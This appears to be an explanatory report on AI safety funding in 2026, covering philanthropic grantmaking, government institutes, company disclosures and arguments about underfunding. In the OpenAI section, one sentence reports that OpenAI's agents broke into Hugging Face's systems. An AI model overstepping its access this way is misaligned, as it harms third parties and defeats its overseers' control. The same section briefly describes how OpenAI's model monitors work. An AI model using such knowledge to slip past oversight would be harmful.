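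The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, of which $40.5 million went to a programme for community nonprofits, leaving almost nothing for safety. It repeated the programme in 2026. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for purposes such as local journalism and help with housing or disability benefits.

The money most likely to reach safety researchers is in the "AI resilience" programme, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, writes that the Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, young people's use of AI and the safety of models. Zaremba gives no separate figure for model safety, so it could be anything from a small part of the $130 million to most of it. He does say what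 the Foundation wants to support, which includes alignment science and independent institutions that evaluate models. (OpenAI's $7.5 million for a British alignment fund came from the company.)

An evaluator funded by the OpenAI Foundation may end up testing the products of OpenAI, the source of the Foundation's wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits worry about the Foundation's independence and accountability because it remains so closely tied to OpenAI. A grant can still pay for honest work, but the evaluator would know that a damaging test result could lower the value of the Foundation's assets.

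### How a grant decision works

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of the projects it funds through their own research rather than through unsolicited applications, although the organisation also publishes calls for proposals on particular topics. One grantmaker, the primary investigator, looks into each project and makes the case for it, judging whether the grant would do more good per dollar than other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, after a reorganisation meant to speed up decisions.

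Grant approval can be very fast. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. His planned institute is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The drawback is that very few people need to agree. If the investigator has a blind spot about a type of research, the second person may not know enough about the topic to notice. Coefficient Giving says the main constraint on its work is staff time, which also limits how many projects it can consider.

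SFF's method, called the S-process, combines the judgements of several part-time evaluators. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, depending on how much that applicant already has. The estimates normally fall as the total rises, because a group that badly needs its first $100,000 may have no good use for its tenth. The evaluators discuss and revise their estimates, and Tallinn, the donor, decides how much of the money each evaluator controls. A program then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time giving a small amount to the applicant where that evaluator expects it to do the most good. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

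Suppose that two evaluators, Ana and Ben, control $200,000 each and take turns to give $100,000. They have scored what the first, second and third $100,000 would achieve for three applicants:

| Evaluator | Research lab | Fellowship | Policy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 2 | 7, 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 6, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 2 | 7, 2, 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab, which she scores at 10. Ben scores a second $100,000 for the lab at only 4, so he gives to the fellowship, which he scores at 8. Ana then gives the lab its second $100,000, her best remaining option at 8. Ben scores the policy group at 7 and more money for the fellowship at 5, so he gives to the policy group. The lab ends up with $200,000, and the fellowship and the policy group get $100,000 each.

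A committee that averaged the scores would instead have given the lab and the fellowship $200,000 each and the policy group nothing. The averages are 8 and 6 for the lab's first two steps, 7.5 and 5 for the fellowship's, and 4 for the policy group's first. Under the S-process, one evaluator who strongly believes in a project can fund it even if a colleague thinks it is nearly worthless. This is useful in a field where experts disagree about which research will help, but it also means one evaluator's mistake can get a bad project funded.

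The donor still has a lot of power. If Tallinn trusted Ana more and gave her $300,000 and Ben $100,000, Ana would make the last choice in the example. She would fund the fellowship, and the policy group would again get nothing. The scores are also guesses, however precise they look, and an evaluator could understate the value of a popular applicant, hoping that someone else will fund it.

The S-process is also slower. Applications for SFF's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and the recommendations were due between September and November. SFF also offers faster grants, typically up to $400,000, to applicants who can't wait. Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process meant to take less of everyone's time. It planned four rounds a year and was due to announce its first recommendations on 23 October 2026.

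### What happens when a donor disappears

The field lost a major donor in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched a charity, the FTX Future Fund, that February. By August the fund had promised roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy's in 2023, when the outside count found $46 million for the whole year. The grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund shut down.

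Grantees lost their future income, and many who had received money in the three months before the bankruptcy also had to return it, even if they had done nothing wrong and had already planned around it or hired people. Some of the $32 million may never have been paid.

AI safety research kept growing after FTX's funding ended, even on a cautious reading of the headcounts. This is only limited reassurance, because FTX was a new donor and the older ones remained. Losing Coefficient Giving would be much worse. Its $1 billion for 2026 would be about 60% of the total for all the funders named here, even if Longview doubled its figure for the first half of the year, the others gave as much as they planned, and all of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience money went to AI safety.

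Coefficient Giving is trying to rely less on the couple behind Good Ventures. Other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Good Ventures still provided up to four-fifths of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025.

Even a solvent donor can cause trouble for grantees by changing its mind. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Within months the organisation was on track to nearly triple it, partly because the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect very powerful AI sooner. The increase was good for grantees, but another change in forecast could presumably lead to a quick cut.

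Some grantees protect themselves by raising money from several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) argues that having several funders helps it keep its research independent and survive changes in what funders want. Resolution, by contrast, has started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder and hopes to bring in others once it has results.

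### Whether funders steer the research

If one organisation provides most of the money, its opinions could shape what researchers study, even if it never interferes in their work. Researchers know what it prefers to fund, and those who need a salary have a reason to propose that. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team published a detailed call for proposals on its priority research directions, and its giving more than tripled that year. Researchers with ideas outside those directions could compete for less of the new money.

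A funder's beliefs about when very powerful AI will arrive may matter just as much. Someone who expects it within a few years will tend to prefer projects that can finish by then, and may see less point in training students who will do their best work in 15 years. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans specifically for AI arriving that soon. It says that its other teams plan for a range of timelines, and that most of its work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive.

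Berger himself warns against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. His preferred protection is to fund anything that does enough good per dollar, so that researchers with quite different strategies can qualify. This helps but doesn't remove the problem, because the funder's staff still have to estimate how much good a project would do. A grantmaker who doubts that a line of research can work will give it a low estimate and turn it down, even without intending to steer the field.

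Funders may also follow the research. Coefficient Giving says it expanded its technical grants because better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical. Researchers could have moved towards the same experiments for the same reason, even without grants. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing what researchers with and without such grants worked on before and after the call for proposals.

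This influence appears to have limits. In the three-conference count, only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers with available text had a confirmed link to a tracked safety organisation or funder. The true share is probably higher, since authors don't always name their funders, but people on university or company salaries probably wrote many of these papers. Philanthropists probably have much more influence over independent nonprofits and the training of new researchers, where grants pay for most of the work.

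### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund and agreed to match the shares employees give to charity.

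Anthropic's match for employees' share pledges is unusually generous. According to *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a UA.News summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. The $156 billion also includes about $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund. It does not seem to include the founders' shares, since their pledge is several times the estimate for employees.

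Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety research. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that the likely recipients include safety groups and organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways to do good and also supports global health and animal welfare. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, which is outside most definitions of safety research. Even one percent of the employees' pledges and the company's match would be $760 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

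The money will probably arrive slowly. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price may be very different by then. Some will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later, so money they have already donated may not reach a research group for years. Kumar Garg, president of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, points out that spending charitable money well is hard.

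New donors would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, and KSL quotes Berger as saying that he does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". But they would tie more of the field's income to AI companies' share prices. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, and the Anthropic donors hold Anthropic stock. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If AI shares crashed, several of these donors could become much poorer at the same time. Safety researchers' funding would also depend on the success of the companies whose models they are supposed to criticise.

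## Government and company funding

Governments pay for AI safety mainly through their AI safety institutes, which also test models and advise officials. Grants to outside researchers seem to be a smaller part of their spending. Frontier developers probably spend more on safety than any government does, but they don't appear to publish their safety budgets, so estimates depend on a few partial figures. Companies also give outside researchers money, computing power and access to models. This support allows some research that would otherwise be very hard to do, but it gives companies influence over people who are supposed to check their work.

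### Public budgets

The United Kingdom appears to spend the most. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, the British AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million presumably covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give a period. The new money would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, or nearly triple the budget if spent in one.

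Much of the rest of that package has a similar label but funds projects that use AI to protect against other dangers. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association for British technology companies, puts the "AI security" part at over £415 million. Most of that is not AI safety funding, since £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million is for cyber defence.

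The AI Security Institute's budget also covers more than research. The institute tests leading models before release, informs policymakers, does its own research, and provides more than £15 million in grants. If it paid out £15 million in one year, grants would be just under a quarter of the £66 million. The real share may well be lower, because the grant money probably covers more than one year. None of these figures separates testing from research, and the two overlap when, for example, a researcher designs a better test for deception.

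Some of the AI Security Institute's grants are small. The institute's *Grants* describes a first scheme that supported 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as financial markets and energy grids. The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, has £5 million for work on problems such as misuse and attacks on AI systems. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, enough to fund between 25 and 100 projects.

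Politics can also make public funding less certain. In July 2026 a new British government decided to disband the department that houses the institute. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that the department's replacement would take 12 months to get going, "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly. The extra £120 million three months later suggests that the institute kept its political support.

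The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year according to the Mint column, about a ninth of the British budget. That figure excludes research grants from science agencies such as the National Science Foundation, so it does not cover all American public funding.

| Government | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Testing, advice, staff, research and grants |
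| United States | About $10 million a year | The government's testing centre |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | The Canadian AI Safety Institute, including its research programme |
| Singapore | S$50 million, announced in 2022 | A research centre on digital trust that later became the country's AI safety institute |
| European Union | No separate figure available | The AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act |
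| Japan | No separate figure available | An institute inside a government technology agency |
| South Korea | No separate figure available | An institute inside a public electronics research institute |
| China | No separate figure available | A network of existing research institutions |

Governments with no figure in the table may still spend money on this work. An institute inside a larger agency may share the agency's staff and offices, and the members of a network may each pay for their own work. The problem with Singapore's figure is that the government promised the money two years before the centre became a safety institute.

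### The Alignment Project

The British institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which combines money from governments, companies and philanthropists. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Not all of their contributions are public, so it is hard to say how much of the £27 million is taxpayers' money.

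The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and the AI Security Institute judged its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, as well as the team's ability. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the results of this stage. The institute rejected almost nine in ten applicants at this stage and gave the 101 shortlisted teams about four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding.

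The winning projects come from eight countries and extend well beyond computer science, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a team studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

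Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and can come with computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but this may be harder for an independent researcher or a new company. The rules allow one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Canada is making a small public contribution to the project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive C$165,000 for one year, possibly with a second. The first year costs C$660,000, and a second year for all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the C$1 million announced. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the Canadian programme, also belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition, so adding its C$1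 million to the £27 million could count the same money twice.

It is unclear how much of the £27 million is left. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described it as the total funding available, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* gives over £27 million as the amount awarded in the first round. If the latter is correct, the average grant was about £450,000 and most of the original money is gone. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but the institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so there are no second-round results.

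### What companies disclose

No frontier developer appears to publish an annual budget for safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, and described the returns on safety investments as unclear. Anthropic also warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

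In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for the public to track, one of which is how computing power is divided. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. The week may also be unrepresentative, since a single large training run could lower the safety share.

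A second figure from the same post, about 12%, is harder to use because news outlets disagree about what it means. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* presents it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presents it as the share of research computing that goes to AI-driven work of any kind, which would not measure safety work.

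The 6% figure allows a rough guess at the money involved. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $356 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. The true amount could be quite different, because the sample week falls outside that half-year and the two sources may define research computing differently. The estimate also excludes researchers' salaries.

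In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team over four years, but the team reportedly never received it. The pledge did not cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's supply grew fivefold, for example, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported another 20% figure in August 2026, for the computing power used by a new system that monitors OpenAI's models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is an addition to the computing power used by the monitored work, not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers. If that work needs 100 units, the monitoring needs about 20 more, though the amount varies a lot with the type of work. Detectors that need little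 computing power scan a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word), and specialised AI agents examine anything suspicious. Work that OpenAI doesn't monitor needs none of this extra computing power, so monitoring uses a smaller share of the company's total. Most of the extra computing power also goes to running a safeguard, not to research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. New hires and researchers who moved from other work both contributed. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 10 full-time researchers to about 18, or from 200 to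 354.

Because companies disclose little about their spending, some outsiders count publications instead. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has fallen. Its author acknowledges that the research itself may not have changed, because the teams that build products may just be publishing more.

### Why a safety budget is hard to define

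Suppose a company spends $10 million on training a coding model to report when it has not finished a task. Customers want this because false reports of success waste their time, and safety researchers want it because such reports make a model harder to supervise. The company could count the full $10 million as safety spending, or none of it, since it would have done the work anyway to improve its product. It could also count only the amount beyond what made commercial sense. A government or philanthropist deciding what to fund would probably find that last figure the most useful, but nobody can observe what the company would have spent without a concern for safety.

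Counting the safety team's budget avoids this guess, but the result depends on how the company organises its staff. If a safety team builds a filter and hands it to a product team, the safety budget no longer includes the cost of maintaining it, even though the filter is still running. A company could also raise its reported safety spending by moving the people who handle ordinary abuse complaints into a safety department.

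Computing power is no easier to divide. Anthropic runs its own as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Safety's share also depends on how much computing power other research uses. If that amount doubled while safety research used the same amount as before, Anthropic's 6% would fall to about 3%.

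Companies' disclosures about safety research would be more useful if they reported money, staff and computing power separately and gave a rule for classifying projects that serve both safety and other purposes. The rule would be partly arbitrary, but a company that applied it every year would at least produce a meaningful trend. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures such as its division of computing power. The evaluators could check whether Anthropic applies its definition consistently, even if other companies use different ones.

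### Company support for outside researchers

The companies' main joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, is small compared with their own budgets. Its corporate backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In a recent round, 11 projects shared more than $5 million, according to the Forum. They were chosen from over 100 proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Among the funded projects, Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is building monitors to detect signs of scheming without access to a model's internal workings.

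Companies also support outside research. Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences issued a joint call in 2026 for research on systems of many AI agents, and Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays people to work on safety projects for several months.

Some of the support comes as credits, which let researchers use a company's models without paying. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If both companies had that margin and valued the credits at their normal prices, the full £200 million would cost them about £30 million to provide. The cost is higher when computing power is scarce, as Anthropic says it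 is, because free use may then displace paying customers. The credits' value to the laboratory depends on how much it can use the models, since credits can't pay salaries.

Access to a model can be more valuable to safety researchers than money. Anyone with an account can study how a released model answers questions, but looking inside a proprietary model, or testing it before release, normally requires the developer's cooperation, so a philanthropist who pays researchers' salaries usually cannot give them this access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure environment on site.

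### Conflicts of interest

A company that pays for research on its own products has an interest in the results. It can influence the research without asking anyone to change a finding, by favouring projects that are unlikely to embarrass it or by ending a critic's access to its models. Researchers who expect this may avoid certain questions even if the company never pressures them.

A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. This doesn't prove that sponsors distorted the research, since companies may choose to test products they already expect to work. The effect could be weaker in AI safety, where many papers are about neural networks in general and no company gains from a particular answer. The comparison fits best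 for evaluations of a specific model, because a bad result could delay its launch.

Refusing company money would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. Evaluators would still need the companies' cooperation to study unreleased models, and several of the largest philanthropists hold fortunes in AI shares. Government institutes also work closely with the companies they test. Limiting how funders can use their influence is a more realistic aim.

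The Alignment Project tries to do this by excluding the research sponsors who helped applicants from the panel's final assessment. OpenAI says its contribution will not influence how the project chooses grantees, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The institute announced OpenAI's support with the first awards, about three months after the planned date for funding decisions, so OpenAI probably had little chance to affect that round. But the project's rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the institute may set different grant terms. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined by the launch and could have used these rules in the first round, but it is not clear whether either did.

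Expert advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received a grant. Among the other members, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because the field is small and many of the people qualified to judge a proposal have ties to an applicant or a funder. The institute's announcement of the grants mentions the reviewers and the moderation board but does not name them, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone stepped aside when their own organisation applied. The institute could easily improve this by publishing names and recusals.

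The AI Safety Fund has become less independent of the companies. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that the institute was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum then took over, so an industry body now runs a fund for research on its own members' products. Some of the grants could still produce results that are uncomfortable for those members, such as the grants for Apollo Research's work on scheming and for a project on automated attacks that test biosecurity safeguards. The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, which gives the Forum a good deal of influence over what researchers study.

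Apollo Research now also assesses OpenAI, one of the fund's backers. A single grant from a pool with several donors is a fairly weak tie. An evaluator that relied on OpenAI for most of its income would have a much stronger reason to please it. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The publication terms may matter most, because if a company could block a report, readers might never learn the findings, even though they would know who had paid the assessors.

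## Whether the field is underfunded

Philanthropists and governments put somewhere between $0.5 billion and $1.75 billion into AI safety in 2026. Whether this is too little depends on how much risk another dollar would remove, which nobody has measured, so the case that the field is underfunded rests mostly on economic theory. The theory gives good reasons to expect too little safety work, but it doesn't show that larger research grants would fix the shortage, because some of the missing work depends more on people, rules or companies' cooperation than on money.

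### Adding up a year's funding

Adding up funders' grants for the year is the simplest way to estimate total funding, but it goes wrong mainly because many grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three, which makes $138 million in commitments. If both organisations spend the money evenly, they will use about $58 million in each of the first two years and $23 million in the third. Counting the full $138 million in 2026 would therefore give more than twice the amount they use that year, and totals for the next two years would miss these grants.

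Money that is granted onward, such as the part of Resolution's grant that it will give to other researchers, can also be counted more than once, which makes a total too high. Unpublished grants make any total built from Coefficient Giving's public database too low. Coefficient Giving's announced totals avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check which grants they include.

The table gives a low and a high estimate of outside funding (money from philanthropists and governments) for 2026. The low estimate is meant to count what recipients could spend during the year, and the high one counts everything that funders promised or planned.

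| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $260 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $354 million |
| Other private funders | $50 million | $290 million |
| British, American and Canadian institutes | $105 million | $105 million |
| Total | $475 million | $1,749 million |

The low figure for Coefficient Giving assumes that recipients spend each year's commitments evenly over the following two years, so spending in 2026 is half of the $168 million committed in 2024 plus half of the $351 million committed in 2025. The low column also uses Longview's 2025 level, the bottom of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's planned range and about a third of Macroscopic's plan. It excludes the OpenAI Foundation, which was still finalising its grants. The high column uses double Longview's figure for the first half of the year and the other funders' plans in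 full. It excludes Lightcone Commons because most of that fund's money appears to come from donors already in the table.

Most of the gap between the columns comes from timing. A figure nearer the low end is a better estimate of how much safety work is going on, while comparing commitments in both years is a better way to measure how fast funding is growing. Both columns include policy work, training and model testing as well as research. They leave out national science agencies, ordinary university salaries, individual donors who give directly and governments that publish no figure, so the true total could be higher than either.

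There is no reliable way to include AI companies' own safety spending in the total. One method is to multiply the number of safety staff by an assumed $600,000 each for pay and overheads. This gives $51 million a year using the 85 technical staff that the 2025 headcount listed for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or $224 million using the 373 safety staff in Olson's Bloomberg column. Both figures leave out most of the computing power, which at Anthropic alone may have cost about $356 million in six months. A total for the whole industry would therefore depend mostly on which of these methods was used.

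### Safety's share of AI spending

People often compare safety funding with total AI spending to argue that safety is underfunded. The result depends heavily on what "AI spending" includes.

Outside safety funding is smallest relative to data-centre investment. Anthropic could pay as much as $807 billion over the next ten years under its contracts for data centres, chips and computing power, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Outside safety funding for 2026 is between 0.06% and 0.2% of that ten-year total, or between 0.6% and 2.2% of the yearly average.

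Much of that equipment will serve customers. If Anthropic doubled its data centres to serve twice as many customers, it would not necessarily need twice as much safety research. The comparison is better evidence of how little outsiders can afford. Resolution says the difference in capital between nonprofits and frontier developers has long held the field back, and even with $160 million it plans no large training runs.

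Research and development is a closer comparison, since it covers the work that makes models more capable. About 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in the week the company measured. Soni reports for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the company classified computing power that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capability work.

That rule could greatly change safety's measured share. Suppose that out of every 100 units of research computing, six go to work that is mainly about safety and ten to work that serves both purposes equally. Safety's share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if the company splits the shared work evenly, and 16% if it counts all of it as safety.

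Safety's share of spending is also smaller if the total includes computing for customers. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, and the rough estimate of $356 million for safety would be 4% of that.

Staff figures have the same problem. The 373 safety staff in Olson's column make up 3.4% of the companies' workforce, which includes salespeople and lawyers. If a quarter of employees were researchers, including all the safety staff, then safety staff would make up about 14% of researchers. This comparison gives some indication of hiring priorities, but it leaves out any safety work that other teams do.

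| Comparison | Safety's share | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside funding and a tenth of Anthropic's infrastructure agreements | 0.6–2.2% | How far outsiders' resources fall short of a large developer's |
| Anthropic's safety computing and all its research computing | 6% | How one company divided its research in one week |
| Anthropic's safety computing and all its computing and infrastructure costs | About 4% | Safety's rough place in the company's largest expense |
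| Safety staff and all staff at AI companies | 3.4% | Hiring priorities, under a loose definition of safety |

None of these shares shows how much would be enough. If AI investment halved in a crash, safety's share of it could double without anyone doing more safety research. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a target, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but it is a share of computing power rather than money, and it excludes some of the work that the target would cover.

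A share is probably most useful for following one company over time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work in a database and publish how much goes to capabilities research. They want to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, so they mainly distinguish capabilities work from everything else. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the error could be as large as a typical safety budget. The method would then detect a big cut in capabilities research more reliably than a small rise in safety research.

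### The public-goods argument

The usual economic argument that the field is underfunded is that anyone can use a published safety result, so whoever paid for it captures only a small part of the benefit. Companies and countries therefore pay for less research than would be best for everyone. On this view, more money from philanthropists or governments would buy more safety.

The idea of a public good describes published research well, but companies keep some of their safety work secret. They have commercial reasons, and sometimes good safety reasons, since a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone build a weapon. Secret knowledge is not a public good, because the company can exclude others from it, but the resulting reduction in risk may still be one. If a company uses a secret method to stop its model from helping with an attack, the people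 who would have died benefit without hearing of the method. Secrecy is wasteful mainly because other developers have to pay for the same discovery again or do without it.

Some safety work also helps to sell products, so the company that does it captures part of the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to develop and brings the company $12 million in extra sales. The company will pay for it without a grant. If the safeguard brings in only $6 million but saves other people $20 million in damage, the company will not develop it, even though society would gain $16 million. The argument for outside funding is strongest in cases like the second one. A funder who supports any project labelled "safety" will also pay for some work that companies would have funded themselves.

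It is hard to know how common each case is. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-first company, told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. That suggests the company doesn't expect sales to cover the full cost, but companies have legal reasons to sound cautious in a prospectus.

A more serious objection is that some safety research makes AI more capable, and so may speed up the danger it is meant to reduce. For example, training on human preferences made chatbots better at following instructions and also much more useful. A grant for such work could do more harm than good. This is a reason to choose projects carefully, but the objection applies much less to a test that detects deception than to a general training method.

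Even if the market underprovides all of this research, total funding may not be too low, because philanthropists and governments already pay for it. Coefficient Giving, for example, roughly tripled its commitments in 2026. The theory predicts that self-interested companies will do too little, but philanthropists can't use it to work out whether the gap is $100 million or $100 billion.

More research grants would not fix a second market failure, in which a developer that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue while everyone shares the risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones describes the resulting race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will continue whatever it does, and that it may be more careful than they are, so it should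 keep racing. Published safety research could make the race less dangerous, but every company would still have the same reason to continue.

### When the best, the total or the weakest effort counts

The value of more money also depends on how efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes public goods that depend on the single best effort, the sum of all efforts, and the weakest effort. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe. The benefit of cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total that all countries cut. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, because the disease could come back from any country that failed to eliminate it.

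Suppose three developers put 2, 3 and 10 units of effort into safety. The public gets 10 units of protection if only the best effort counts, 15 if the total counts and 2 if only the weakest counts. A grant that raises the middle developer's effort from 3 to 8 adds 5 units of protection if the total counts and none in the other two cases.

A new alignment method is closest to the best-effort case. If one group finds a training method that reliably works and publishes it, others don't need to find it again. Nobody knows in advance which group will succeed, so it is worth funding several groups working on different ideas rather than giving everything to the strongest one. If each of five independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 41%. Extra groups add much less if they all try the same idea, because if one fails, the others probably will too.

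Separate efforts to find flaws in models roughly add up. Each red team can discover problems that others missed, and accident reports become more useful as they accumulate. Returns fall as the work grows, because later teams will often find the same flaws again. Training new researchers works in a similar way.

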